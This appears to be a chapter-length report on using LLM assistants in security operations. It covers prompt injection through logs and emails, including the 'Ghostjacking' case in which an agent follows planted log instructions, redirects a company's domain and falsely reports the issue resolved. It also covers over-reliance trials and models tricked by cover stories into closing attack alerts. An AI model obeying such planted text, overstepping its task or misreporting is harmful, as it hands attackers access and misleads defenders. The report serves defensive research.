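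### Instructions hidden in logs and emails

An LLM receives its instructions and the material it should analyse as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text that the model treats as an instruction. Security assistants are unusually exposed because attackers write part of the evidence. For example, a log may record the username an attacker typed or the web address they requested.

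Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how text planted in logs affected GPT-4o mini, a small older model. They built artificial logs with 120 attacks per test, planted text in each attack's entry, and asked the model to classify the event, summarise it or recommend a response. Of the four kinds of planted text they tried, blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, but false claims of authority and imitations of the system's own output often worked.

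They also tried three defences, all of which marked the log fields as untrusted data. One added a keyword filter, and another restricted the model to a few fixed answers. Averaged over all the tests, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% of the time with fixed answers, the most effective of the three.

That average understates the risk, because it includes kinds of text that hardly ever worked, and a real attacker would use the best one. The table shows how often the most effective text succeeded in each test.

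| Task | No defence | Fields marked as data | Marked, plus keyword filter | Marked, plus fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. In the 96% case, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. It almost never called the attack benign outright, so software that only looks for a wrong "benign" label would miss the problem. The exact percentages are a poor guide to current models or real logs, but a newer product has shown the same weakness.

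In August 2026, Tenet, a start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated an attack it calls Ghostjacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious web request and copied it word for word into a log. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log. It redirected the company's domain to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Anthropic's Claude Code.

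In another of Tenet's tests, the AI assistant in Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, read a planted error report and presented the false fix in it as its own recommendation. The fix no longer looked like it came from an outsider, and a coding agent that trusted the assistant ran the attacker's code.

These were demonstrations by a company with a product to sell, but criminals have started to use the technique too. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the security firm Mandiant responded to break-ins linked to a group that used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners. These incidents don't show how often the technique works.

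Emails can carry instructions as well. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let hidden text in an email make an AI office assistant leak documents without anyone clicking anything. A security assistant that reads the company's phishing mailbox is more exposed, since attackers wrote much of the mail it reads there. Planted text can also arrive in support tickets, fraud alerts and vendor bulletins, according to Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026).

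### Five reports and one observation

Suppose the analyst on the finance laptop case uses an assistant to look up the IP address behind the download. The assistant finds five reports that link the address to a criminal group and calls the link "confirmed by five sources". Before accepting that, the analyst records where each report got the claim.

| Report | Date | Stated basis | Origin of the claim |
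|---|---|---|---|
| A: security vendor's blog | 3 March | Traffic from one infected machine | The vendor's own observation |
| B: news article | 4 March | Link to A | A |
| C: AI-written daily digest | 5 March | Link to B | A, through B |
| D: industry group's bulletin | 9 March | "Open sources" | A (same misspelt malware name) |
| E: list of addresses to block | 10 March | Link to D | A, through D |

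The last column contains one observation. If the vendor misread the traffic, all five reports are wrong.

Suppose a report like the vendor's is wrong one time in five. If five teams had each investigated the address and made their mistakes independently, the chance that all five were wrong would be 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. If the other four reports are copies of the vendor's, the chance is still 1 in 5.

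Links aren't enough to establish where a report came from. Report D cites no source, and only the shared spelling mistake shows that it isn't independent. A report with no stated basis and no such clue should be recorded as "origin unknown", not as a second observation. The company's own case notes should be treated the same way, because an analyst may have taken the address from the vendor's blog last month.

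Asking a second chatbot doesn't help verify a claim if both chatbots drew on the same blog. Separate AI analyses can also be less independent than they look. Stenberg says curl now receives very detailed duplicate reports of a kind that people working separately would not have written.

The coverage of Ghostjacking is an example of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes the same attack as articles by SC Media and SecurityWeek. All three rely on tests by one company, Tenet, so they are not three independent confirmations.

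Some details also changed as the story was repeated. SecurityWeek reported that nearly half of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare and nearly half use Datadog, both affected platforms. In ThreatCluster's *GhostJacking* (2026), a summary that draws on several news articles, this became an attack "affecting at least half of Fortune 500 companies". But a company can use a platform without being open to the attack. Churchill's *The firewall blocked the attack* (2026) reports that Tenet counted 48 organisations with the exact exposed set-up, six of them confirmed in the Fortune 500. Forkast reports more than 15,000 exposed organisations, which may be a count of something else. Anyone who needs the number has to ask Tenet what it counted.

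### Grading sources and recording origins

Intelligence agencies have long graded the source and the claim separately. The Admiralty Code, a scale that NATO countries use, rates a source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and its information from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 are for sources and information that can't be judged. The vendor in the example might be rated B, but its claim can't be rated 1 because sites that repeat it don't independently confirm it.

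A source's grade depends on its track record, and a new source has none. curl's bounty platform lowered the reputation of people who sent in bad reports, but Stenberg found that this did little to deter newcomers, who could open another account the next week. A good grade can also mislead. Cloudflare's log caused a problem because it accurately recorded what the attacker had sent. For logs, mailboxes and tickets, the team needs to check who wrote the text as well as which system stored it.

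For each claim the team might act on, a provenance record should list the publisher, the date, a link to the original passage, how the publisher knows the claim is true, and any AI system that reworded it. An LLM can fill in most of this, but a person should open the link for anything important, because Ranade and colleagues warn that attackers could attach real source details to false claims. Even a genuine record only shows where a claim came from, and the original author may still have been wrong.

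### Limiting what a false source can do

Marking retrieved text as data is easy and worth doing, but Pandey and Bhujang's results show that it isn't enough. They also recommend requiring the model to cite the log fields behind any "benign" verdict, which at least lets the analyst check the evidence. Filters do badly against persistent attackers. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a practitioner's guide, cites a test in which human attackers got past all 12 defences. The guide describes designs that separate the model from the software that approves its actions as more promising, but says that no mainstream agent product has adopted them.

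Restricting the assistant's permissions limits the damage even when the model is fooled. An agent that could read Cloudflare's log but not change the domain settings could not have handed over the domain. It could still have given the analyst a false all-clear, so permissions do little against a corrupted summary. For serious alerts, someone should check the raw log entry before closing the case.

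The strongest protection is to require an independent observation before taking disruptive action. For the address in the example, this could be another organisation's own record of an attack from it, or what the team observes when it runs the downloaded file on an isolated machine. A firewall entry showing that the laptop contacted the address isn't enough, because it doesn't show that the address is malicious.

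This takes time, and for a new attack there may be only one victim who has seen anything. But the team can isolate the finance laptop straight away, because the team itself saw Word start PowerShell there. Blocking the address for the whole company can wait for the test, because it rests on the vendor's single observation.

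## Why analysts accept wrong AI output

Analysts can catch errors by tracing a claim to its source or opening a raw log entry, but they don't always do so. In the finance laptop example, the analyst had enough reason to reject the label "routine software update" but closed the case anyway. Some of these mistakes come from carelessness, but analysts also have a sensible reason to stop checking a tool that is usually right.

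Researchers have interviewed SOC staff about accepting wrong AI output and compared analysts' work with and without AI. The most direct test is to give analysts wrong advice on purpose and count how many follow it.

### What practitioners say about over-reliance

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts and nine were security engineers, who build and maintain the detection tools. Three were red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, and six were managers or security chiefs. All had used LLMs.

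Each participant sketched an ideal AI-assisted workflow, then rated how likely and how serious five risks would be in it: hallucinations (invented or inaccurate output), bias, model drift (performance that worsens as threats change), data leakage and over-reliance. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, mainly because they expected it to lead to missed attacks.

Most participants attributed over-reliance more to people than to technology, and a few admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. Thurner and colleagues grouped the participants' explanations into seven human factors.

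The most obvious reason is lack of expertise. An analyst who doesn't know how software updates normally reach a laptop has no grounds for doubting the assistant's label. Presentation bias makes this worse, because a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. Some participants thought only experts can reliably spot such errors, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that LLMs help junior staff most.

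Time pressure and fatigue tempt analysts to accept an answer without checking it. Checking takes several minutes and usually only confirms the model's answer.

Two further factors, familiarisation and normalisation, develop slowly. With constant use, analysts become less able to check answers independently, and as their trust grows they gradually stop questioning them. In one SOC manager's account of how this could happen, the tool works well in people's private lives and then at work, so they skip one review because it is easier, and then another. Eventually, analysts leave more and more decisions to the model without anyone having agreed to that.

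The last factor, which Thurner and colleagues call identification, is that analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI system. One security chief asked who would be to blame for a model's mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

SOC staff have traditionally complained about false alarms. Participants said that as they hand more decisions to LLMs, they worry more that a model might miss an attack, because that is far worse than a false alarm.

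A majority therefore wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. But every extra alarm adds to the workload, and participants named time pressure as a cause of over-reliance.

The participants recommended many safeguards that they didn't use. Almost all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and supplies them to the model with the question, but only one reported using it. Many suggested fine-tuning a model on security data, but none had done so. They also recommended private hosting to prevent data leaks, although 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models.

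RAG and fine-tuning could reduce errors, but they don't make anyone more likely to catch the ones that remain. One engineer argued that over-reliance wouldn't matter if a model never made mistakes. While models still make mistakes, improving them may lead users to check their output less, because users see less reason to check a tool the longer it goes without an error.

These interviews are evidence of what practitioners believe, but nobody measured how often the participants accepted wrong answers. Participants may have overstated how carefully they check their work, and those who volunteered were probably more interested in LLMs than most practitioners. The high rating for over-reliance also needs some caution, because the researchers put it on the list themselves. They defined it as excessive dependence that may reduce "necessary human oversight", which few security professionals would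 call harmless. They left prompt injection off the list, although many participants raised it without being asked.

### A benchmark of faster and more accurate analysts

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 people in SOC and incident response roles investigated two simulated alerts. One was for unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud, and the other was for a series of failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords. Some participants used ordinary tools, while others used an AI investigation product from Dropzone AI.

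In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of analysts using AI reached the right conclusion on the first alert, against 68% of those working manually. On the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The alliance describes the AI group as "22–29% more accurate", meaning percentage points. The AI group also finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

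Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual group 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The alliance's own figures seem safer to use because they match its headline, but a buyer should check them against the full report.

Dropzone is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance and supported the project. The alliance says in its press release that Dropzone had no influence on the content and that participants were assigned to the two groups at random. Random assignment makes it likely that the tool caused the improvement, at least on these two alerts.

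The alliance's summaries don't describe any case in which the tool was wrong. Both alerts had already been escalated, and participants were asked to validate a malicious finding. If the tool was right both times, a participant who accepted its conclusion without reading the evidence would have scored as well as one who checked everything. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a correct assistant helps, but it doesn't show whether analysts would notice an incorrect one.

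Virtualization Review treats the participants' confidence as evidence against over-reliance, because both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. But by the alliance's accuracy figures, the manual group got about a third of its conclusions wrong despite that confidence. Confidence evidently didn't track accuracy in this exercise, so it can't show whether the AI group relied on the tool too much.

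The results do suggest that AI could leave analysts less tired, which may give them more energy to question its answers. From the first alert to the second, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. The alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, although the second alert may simply have been harder.

### An experiment with 21 students

Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports that, in an experiment, people using LLMs did better on routine security tasks but sometimes followed incorrect suggestions on harder ones.

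The original study was small. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, held two focus groups with master's students who had a cybersecurity background. Eleven worked without AI, and ten could use any LLM they liked. The researchers don't report assigning students at random, and the groups' average ages differed by more than four years.

The LLM's clearest benefit was on a harmless email, which 88% of the LLM group recognised as legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided group. LLM users also did well on questions of medium difficulty, such as choosing a response to suspicious log entries. The benefit was inconsistent on the hardest questions, and several LLM users chose the wrong answer to one about sharing threat intelligence.

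In another hard task, participants matched four defences to four kinds of threat. In Pekaric and colleagues' chart, every LLM user paired redundancy (keeping spare systems) with ransomware, while the unaided students spread their choices over all four threats. The researchers write that LLM users often misapplied redundancy, but they also describe it as a good match for ransomware, so it is hard to say how many of these answers were wrong.

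The models' tendency to make the same errors may matter more than their scores. If ten analysts put the same question to similar models, they may all make the same mistake, and a colleague's second opinion won't help much if the colleague also consulted an LLM.

Help Net Security also reports that the benefits depended on the person. Pekaric and colleagues measured students' psychological resilience, meaning how well someone recovers from stress, but didn't compare novices with experts. In the LLM group, higher resilience correlated strongly with higher scores (0.86). The correlation in the unaided group was 0.49 and could have been due to chance.

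That finding rests on ten people with almost identical resilience scores, averaging 17.9 on a scale from 6 to 30 with a standard deviation of 0.88. It would be unwise to choose staff on this basis. The researchers also didn't separately score the cases in which a model was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often the students accepted bad advice.

### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

At least one trial has given professional analysts deliberately wrong AI verdicts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts the emails employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, and the 167 analysts came from outside the company.

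Each analyst judged 25 real emails as malicious or not. Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups:

- The control group had the emails in random order and no AI.
- The "Aware" group had the emails the agent considered malicious at the front of the queue, and saw its verdicts and explanations.
- The "Blind" group had the same order as the Aware group, but didn't know that an AI had chosen it and saw no verdicts.

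The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create errors. He reversed the verdict on a few emails and replaced each explanation with a plausible one for the new verdict. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

Every queue contained five phishing emails and 20 safe ones. The agent's only errors were a "safe" verdict on one phishing email and a "malicious" verdict on one safe email. Four of the five emails it flagged were phishing, and it caught four of the five phishing emails, so its precision and recall were both 0.8. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its safe verdicts were right.

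The headline results are impressive. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, and their verdict accuracy was up to 77% better. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails in the queue are malicious. If the agent's precision and recall are both 0.8, the gains fall to 5.0 times and 48%. If, in addition, 20% of emails are malicious, as in the trial's queues, analysts find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute.

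The calculations also assume that analysts never open an email the agent considers safe. Skipping those emails accounts for about four fifths of the speed gain. It also means nobody can catch the agent's false "safe" verdicts. With an agent at 0.8, this arrangement caught 70% of phishing emails, against 79% for unaided analysts. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the loss at 4 points and says it isn't statistically significant. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss of 10 points, so it doesn't establish that analysts can gain this speed without losing protection.

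### How the average can hide worse mistakes

In the experiment, the Aware group judged all 25 emails, including those the agent had labelled safe, so we can see how the analysts handled its mistakes. The last row of the table combines Bono's published rates, weighted by the number of emails of each kind.

| Email and agent's verdict | Emails per queue | Analysts correct without AI | Analysts correct with AI |
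|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, labelled malicious | 4 | 82% | 88% |
| Safe, labelled safe | 19 | 65% | 86% |
| Safe, wrongly labelled malicious | 1 | 52% | 46% |
| Phishing, wrongly labelled safe | 1 | 83% | 54% |
| All emails | 25 | 68% | 83% |

Overall, the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were 15 points more accurate. But when the agent labelled a phishing email safe, they missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for unaided analysts on the same kind of email. Each analyst saw one such email, so roughly 25 people in the Aware group and nine in the control group missed it.

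An average can rise despite this because it depends mostly on the cases the AI gets right:

Overall accuracy = (share the AI gets right × analysts' accuracy on those) + (share the AI gets wrong × analysts' accuracy on those)

The agent was right on 23 of the 25 emails, or 92%. On these, analysts with AI were correct 86% of the time and unaided analysts 68%. On the other two, analysts with AI were correct 50% of the time and unaided analysts about 68%:

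- With AI: (0.92 × 0.86) + (0.08 × 0.50) = 0.83
- Without AI: (0.92 × 0.68) + (0.08 × 0.68) = 0.68

Compared with people working alone, those using the agent were about 18 points more accurate on the 23 emails it judged correctly and about 18 points less accurate on the two it got wrong. If analysts kept behaving this way, the agent could get nearly half its verdicts wrong before their average accuracy fell below that of people working alone.

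The table also shows that nearly all of the improvement came from safe emails that unaided analysts had mistaken for phishing. Out of five phishing emails, analysts caught an average of about 4.1 with or without the agent. Clearing safe emails quickly is valuable in a busy SOC, but a manager who sees accuracy rise from 68% to 83% would probably assume that the team is catching more attacks.

### When following the agent makes sense

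It isn't obvious that the analysts trusted the agent too much, since 19 of its 20 "safe" verdicts were right.

Bono gave participants four points for each phishing email they identified and one for each safe email, and paid them according to their points and speed. By the rates in the table, analysts who could see the verdicts earned about 18.5 points on the 20 emails marked "safe", and unaided analysts earned about 15.7. An analyst who accepted all 20 verdicts without looking would have earned 19, so analysts would have earned more by being even less sceptical.

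Whether analysts should accept the agent's "safe" verdicts depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. If catching a phishing email is worth more than correctly clearing about five safe ones, checking the "safe" verdicts is better than accepting them all. If it is worth more than clearing about 14, reading the emails without seeing any verdict is better still, ignoring the extra time. Most phishing emails do little harm, but one that gives an attacker a senior administrator's password can do far more harm than 14 false alarms. Accepting "safe" verdicts can therefore be sensible for bulk mail but reckless for mail sent to administrators.

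Analysts treated the agent's "malicious" verdicts with more care. Those who saw a false one accepted it 54% of the time. 48% of unaided analysts made the same mistake, so the difference could be due to chance. The Aware group also spent 53% longer on each malicious email. Bono concludes that they weren't accepting these verdicts without checking them.

He didn't ask the analysts why they treated the two verdicts differently. A likely reason is that an analyst has to act on a "malicious" verdict but can move on after a "safe" one, which is attractive to someone whose pay depends on speed. Whatever the reason, the result supports the fear of missed attacks that interviewees described to Thurner and colleagues.

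The size of the effect is less certain because Bono created the agent's errors from ordinary phishing emails, which unaided analysts found no harder than the rest. A real agent probably fails more often on emails that people also find difficult. Unaided analysts would then miss more of them, and the gap between analysts with and without the agent would be smaller.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. In the Aware group, the mislabelled phishing email always came after the first five, among emails the agent had labelled safe, while in the control group it could appear anywhere. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts, so its miss rate would help to separate the two effects, but Bono doesn't report it.

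The trial also lasted a single session, and Bono told the analysts how reliable the agent was. In most SOCs, analysts have to learn that by using the agent.

### First impressions and confident wording

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) examines how trust develops over a series of decisions. Participants, not all of whom were professional analysts, triaged simulated alerts with an AI tool that gave both sound and misleading recommendations. The researchers recorded each decision and how long it took, and asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked.

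Participants who saw the tool handle several early alerts correctly often began to accept its advice almost automatically. They decided faster, disagreed less and described their choices as "obvious". Others noticed a misleading recommendation early on and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it had improved. Their caution may have caught some errors, but it also slowed them down when the advice was right.

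Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations phrased as definite statements than ones with qualifications, and even those who had been sceptical sometimes accepted the definite ones. They moved faster towards accepting recommendations automatically when they saw several high-confidence ones in a row. A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for trust because, in the tests on threat reports, models often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

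The explanation based on early errors has a problem. Malamas and Koutras say that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order and that the tool behaved the same way for all of them, so it is unclear how some could have met errors earlier than others. Perhaps the sceptics noticed a mistake that the rest overlooked, which would make their later caution partly a matter of skill or temperament. The study usefully describes how people settle into trust or distrust, but it is weaker evidence of what causes either.

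It still suggests being careful with a product trial. A vendor's demonstration usually consists of alerts the product handles well, so a team that starts with one may have stopped checking its output by the time the first difficult case arrives.

### Whether experience protects analysts

The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that people with little expertise trust automated suggestions more than senior staff do. This is plausible, but the experiments offer little direct support for it.

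In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience had a recall 8 to 9 points higher than the others. He thinks this is because junior staff spend more of their day on reported phishing emails, so practice at one task may matter more than years in the profession. He doesn't say whether junior analysts were more or less likely to believe the agent's errors.

EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) gives some evidence from reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a program does without its source code. With AI help, novices reached an expert level of comprehension. Finding vulnerabilities was the worst use of the AI, because false positives harmed trust and performance. The comparison is loose, since reverse engineers usually have more time per case than a Tier 1 analyst.

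Experienced analysts may also know less about their own decisions than their results suggest. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC. Each analyst judged whether six cases built from the SOC's real alarms were true or false alarms, and explained each decision in their own words.

The analysts made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause of the alarm. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the alarms correctly. Some analysts complained that they lacked information, although they had all the necessary tools.

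A right answer with a wrong explanation can lead to mistakes later. One of the alarms came from the company's own vulnerability scanner, which probes machines on a schedule. An analyst who dismisses it because the traffic comes from an internal address makes the correct decision. But an intruder who has taken over a laptop will also scan the network from an internal address, and the analyst would dismiss that alarm for the same reason.

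This exercise doesn't measure over-reliance because the analysts had no AI advice. It was also a small test at one SOC, and someone guessing between true and false has a fair chance of being right. But an analyst who doesn't know what caused an alarm will struggle to judge whether an AI's explanation is correct. If the analyst agrees with the AI's verdict and pastes its explanation into the ticket, a manager can't tell from the ticket whether anyone checked the evidence.

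## Deciding which alerts an AI system may close

An analyst who accepts a wrong AI verdict has at least opened the alert, but a SOC can also let the AI close alerts that nobody has opened. Many security professionals would welcome that. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports on a survey of 1,450 of them by the vendor Vectra AI, in which alert triage topped the list of jobs they wanted AI to do. Automatic closing saves the most work, but its mistakes are the hardest to find.

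### Why wrong closures stay hidden

An analyst who investigates a false alarm finds the error, and after a few dozen such errors the team knows the tool is too sensitive and can adjust it.

Suppose the assistant wrongly closes the alert on the finance laptop. It marks the ticket "routine software update", and the ticket looks just like thousands of correct closures. The attacker keeps access, and the team learns of the mistake only if something else exposes the intrusion. Even then, someone has to search the old tickets to find out there was an alert.

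A tool that closes too many alerts can therefore look good on a dashboard. In SANS's 2026 survey, the most common SOC metric was the number of incidents handled, which 70% of respondents reported. Crowley points out that this number doesn't measure whether the team caught the right threats. Wrongly closing an alert lowers the number, because the attack is never counted as an incident.

To count wrong closures, researchers need a set of alerts for which they already know the answers.

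### A model that closed attacks along with false alarms

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built such a set by simulating a large company's network, modelled on what Google has published about its own. The simulated company has 200 employees and 35 log sources. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and plenty of legitimate activity that looks suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

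Detection software combines weak signals about the same person, device or service into one alert with a risk score. An LLM then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some context, such as the person's role and usual working hours. It classifies the alert as "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". A "benign" classification with a stated confidence of at least 70% closes the alert.

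Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4 on a low reasoning setting. The scored period lasted a day and a half and included 73 attacks, of which the detection software caught 39. It raised 114 alerts. Of these, 49 were false positives and 59 showed the model at least one event from an attack. (The other six belonged to attacks, but the events that the model saw did not include the attack itself.)

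| Set-up | False positives per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | – | – | 0.53 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 0.37 |
| Flash-lite with stricter limits | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 | 0.38 |

Recall here is the share of all 73 attacks that still have an alert in the analysts' queue. One attack can raise several alerts, and it drops out of the queue only if the model closes all of them.

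Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but both also lost roughly a third or more of the attacks that the software had already caught. By Canale's published rates, flash-lite left analysts 33 alerts, 29 of them genuine, and closed 81, including 36 that belonged to attacks. The analysts would probably have been pleased with this result, because they would not have been looking at the closed alerts.

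The stricter limits in the last row let flash-lite close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the risk score was below 0.9. That kept alerts open for six of the 17 attacks that had been lost.

The models made the errors by drawing the wrong conclusion from real evidence, not by hallucinating. Neither cited an event that was missing from its evidence. Asking again would not have helped, since all 169 verdicts came out the same in a repeat run.

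Attackers can encourage that conclusion. Canale had another model play an attacker. It could write text into fields such as a command line or the stated reason for using emergency access, see the verdict and try again. Flash-lite had closed 19 of 46 attacks without any such text, and within eight attempts the attacker got it to close 15 of the other 27. The attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 in four of 24 cases. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim of routine maintenance with a ticket number.

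The exact rates may not carry over to a real SOC. The table comes from one simulated run, with about 49 attacks a day on a company of 200 people, which is far more than any real company faces. In other ways the simulation was easier than a real SOC, because every system kept complete logs and the software could link every account to its owner. Canale, the sole author, was also testing an architecture from his own design essay.

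### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a different model in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed logs from a four-day attack scenario through a SIEM and had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. They tried five ways of organising the work, from a single quick pass to repeated searches with self-review. The model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts under every method, and 70% under the worst.

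The quick pass did best of the five. By its published scores, about 92% of the alerts it closed were benign. Closing every alert unread would have scored 82%, because that share of all the alerts was benign. A vendor that advertises the accuracy of its closures should also say what share of attacks its product mistakenly closes.

The investigation records suggest that the model made errors partly because it tended to take empty search results as a sign that nothing was wrong. With repeated searches, it dismissed 99% of attack alerts when every search came back empty and 30% when at least one returned records. An empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine.

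Across the five approaches, the model closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18%) belonged to the attack. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole sample, so these closures were no safer than closing alerts at random.

Asking the model to check its own decisions lowered its accuracy. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

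### Stricter conditions for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system with a higher standard for closing alerts. One AI agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The third agent can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or if the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it. The system dismissed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier approaches.

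That is a big improvement for modest extra work, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers scored the new system on the same alerts that had revealed the old systems' faults. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web server errors, and neither rule produced any benign alerts in the sample. A one-line instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives. The result needs repeating on attacks that are harder to tell from normal activity.

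Canale restricted what the model may decide. In his recommended set-up, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do certain rare and severe signals. Over three simulated runs, the detection software caught 127 attacks, 102 of which reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, while false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, it missed four attacks.

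Canale's comparisons suggest that better detection software helped more than the restrictions he credits. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks with the simpler software and 67% with software that traced each attack across linked accounts and devices, with the same number of false positives. The better software raised several alerts per attack. The model still closed 109 alerts that showed it attack events, but in the first three runs each of those attacks had another alert in the queue. A SOC whose tools raise only one alert per attack has no other alert to rely on if the model closes that one.

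### What overloaded teams already miss

Few teams investigate every alert, and these error rates look disqualifying only beside a team that does. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, argues that two thirds of SOC teams can't keep up with their alerts, and calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. The usual SOC is much smaller. According to Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, when an earlier SANS survey asked how many people it takes to run a SOC, the most common answer was ten. Ten people working eight hours without a break could spend ten minutes on each of 480 alerts.

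Estimates of the share of alerts that go uninvestigated range from 22% to 63%. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports a median of 22% and an average of 28%. Fuchs says the share is nearly half in many organisations. Vectra's survey found 63%, as did Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026), which surveyed 649 practitioners. Vendors commissioned or sponsored all of this research, and "uninvestigated" probably doesn't mean the same thing in each survey.

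Some of the alerts that people skip are real threats. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to be a serious risk to the business. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* estimates that a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts a year leaves about 50 real threats uninvestigated. The estimate uses data from live deployments of Intezer's own AI product, which investigates every alert. This is evidence that an AI can find attacks in alerts that people skip, but a count of the threats it found can't show how many it dismissed.

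Older automation has a similar measurement problem. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and closes benign alerts. The paper says such systems have low false-negative rates. If those rates are measured against the analysts' own decisions, an attack that both the analysts and the software dismissed counts as a correct closure.

A fair comparison weighs the attack alerts an AI would wrongly close against those the team never opens. If a team chooses alerts at random and investigates 37% of them, it sees 37% of the attacks. An AI that wrongly closes 40% of attack alerts, but leaves few enough alerts for the team to investigate them all, would raise that share to 60%. If the team already investigated 72% of its alerts, the same AI would lower the share of attacks it sees from 72% to 60%.

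Teams open the alerts that look most serious first, so they probably see more attacks than this simple calculation suggests. A team can check this by investigating a random sample of the alerts it would normally leave unread.

Unread alerts also differ from closed ones because a manager can count them and ask for more staff, and an investigator who returns to one knows that nobody has looked at it. A closed alert comes with an explanation that the next reader may believe even if it is wrong.

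### How many closed alerts to check

The usual way to look for wrong closures is to have an analyst investigate a random sample of closed alerts from scratch. The right sample size depends on how rare the errors are.

Let p be the share of closed alerts that really belonged to attacks. The chance that one randomly chosen alert is benign is 1 − p, and the chance that all n alerts in a sample are benign is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one missed attack, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

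n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of closures that are attacks | Alerts to check | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

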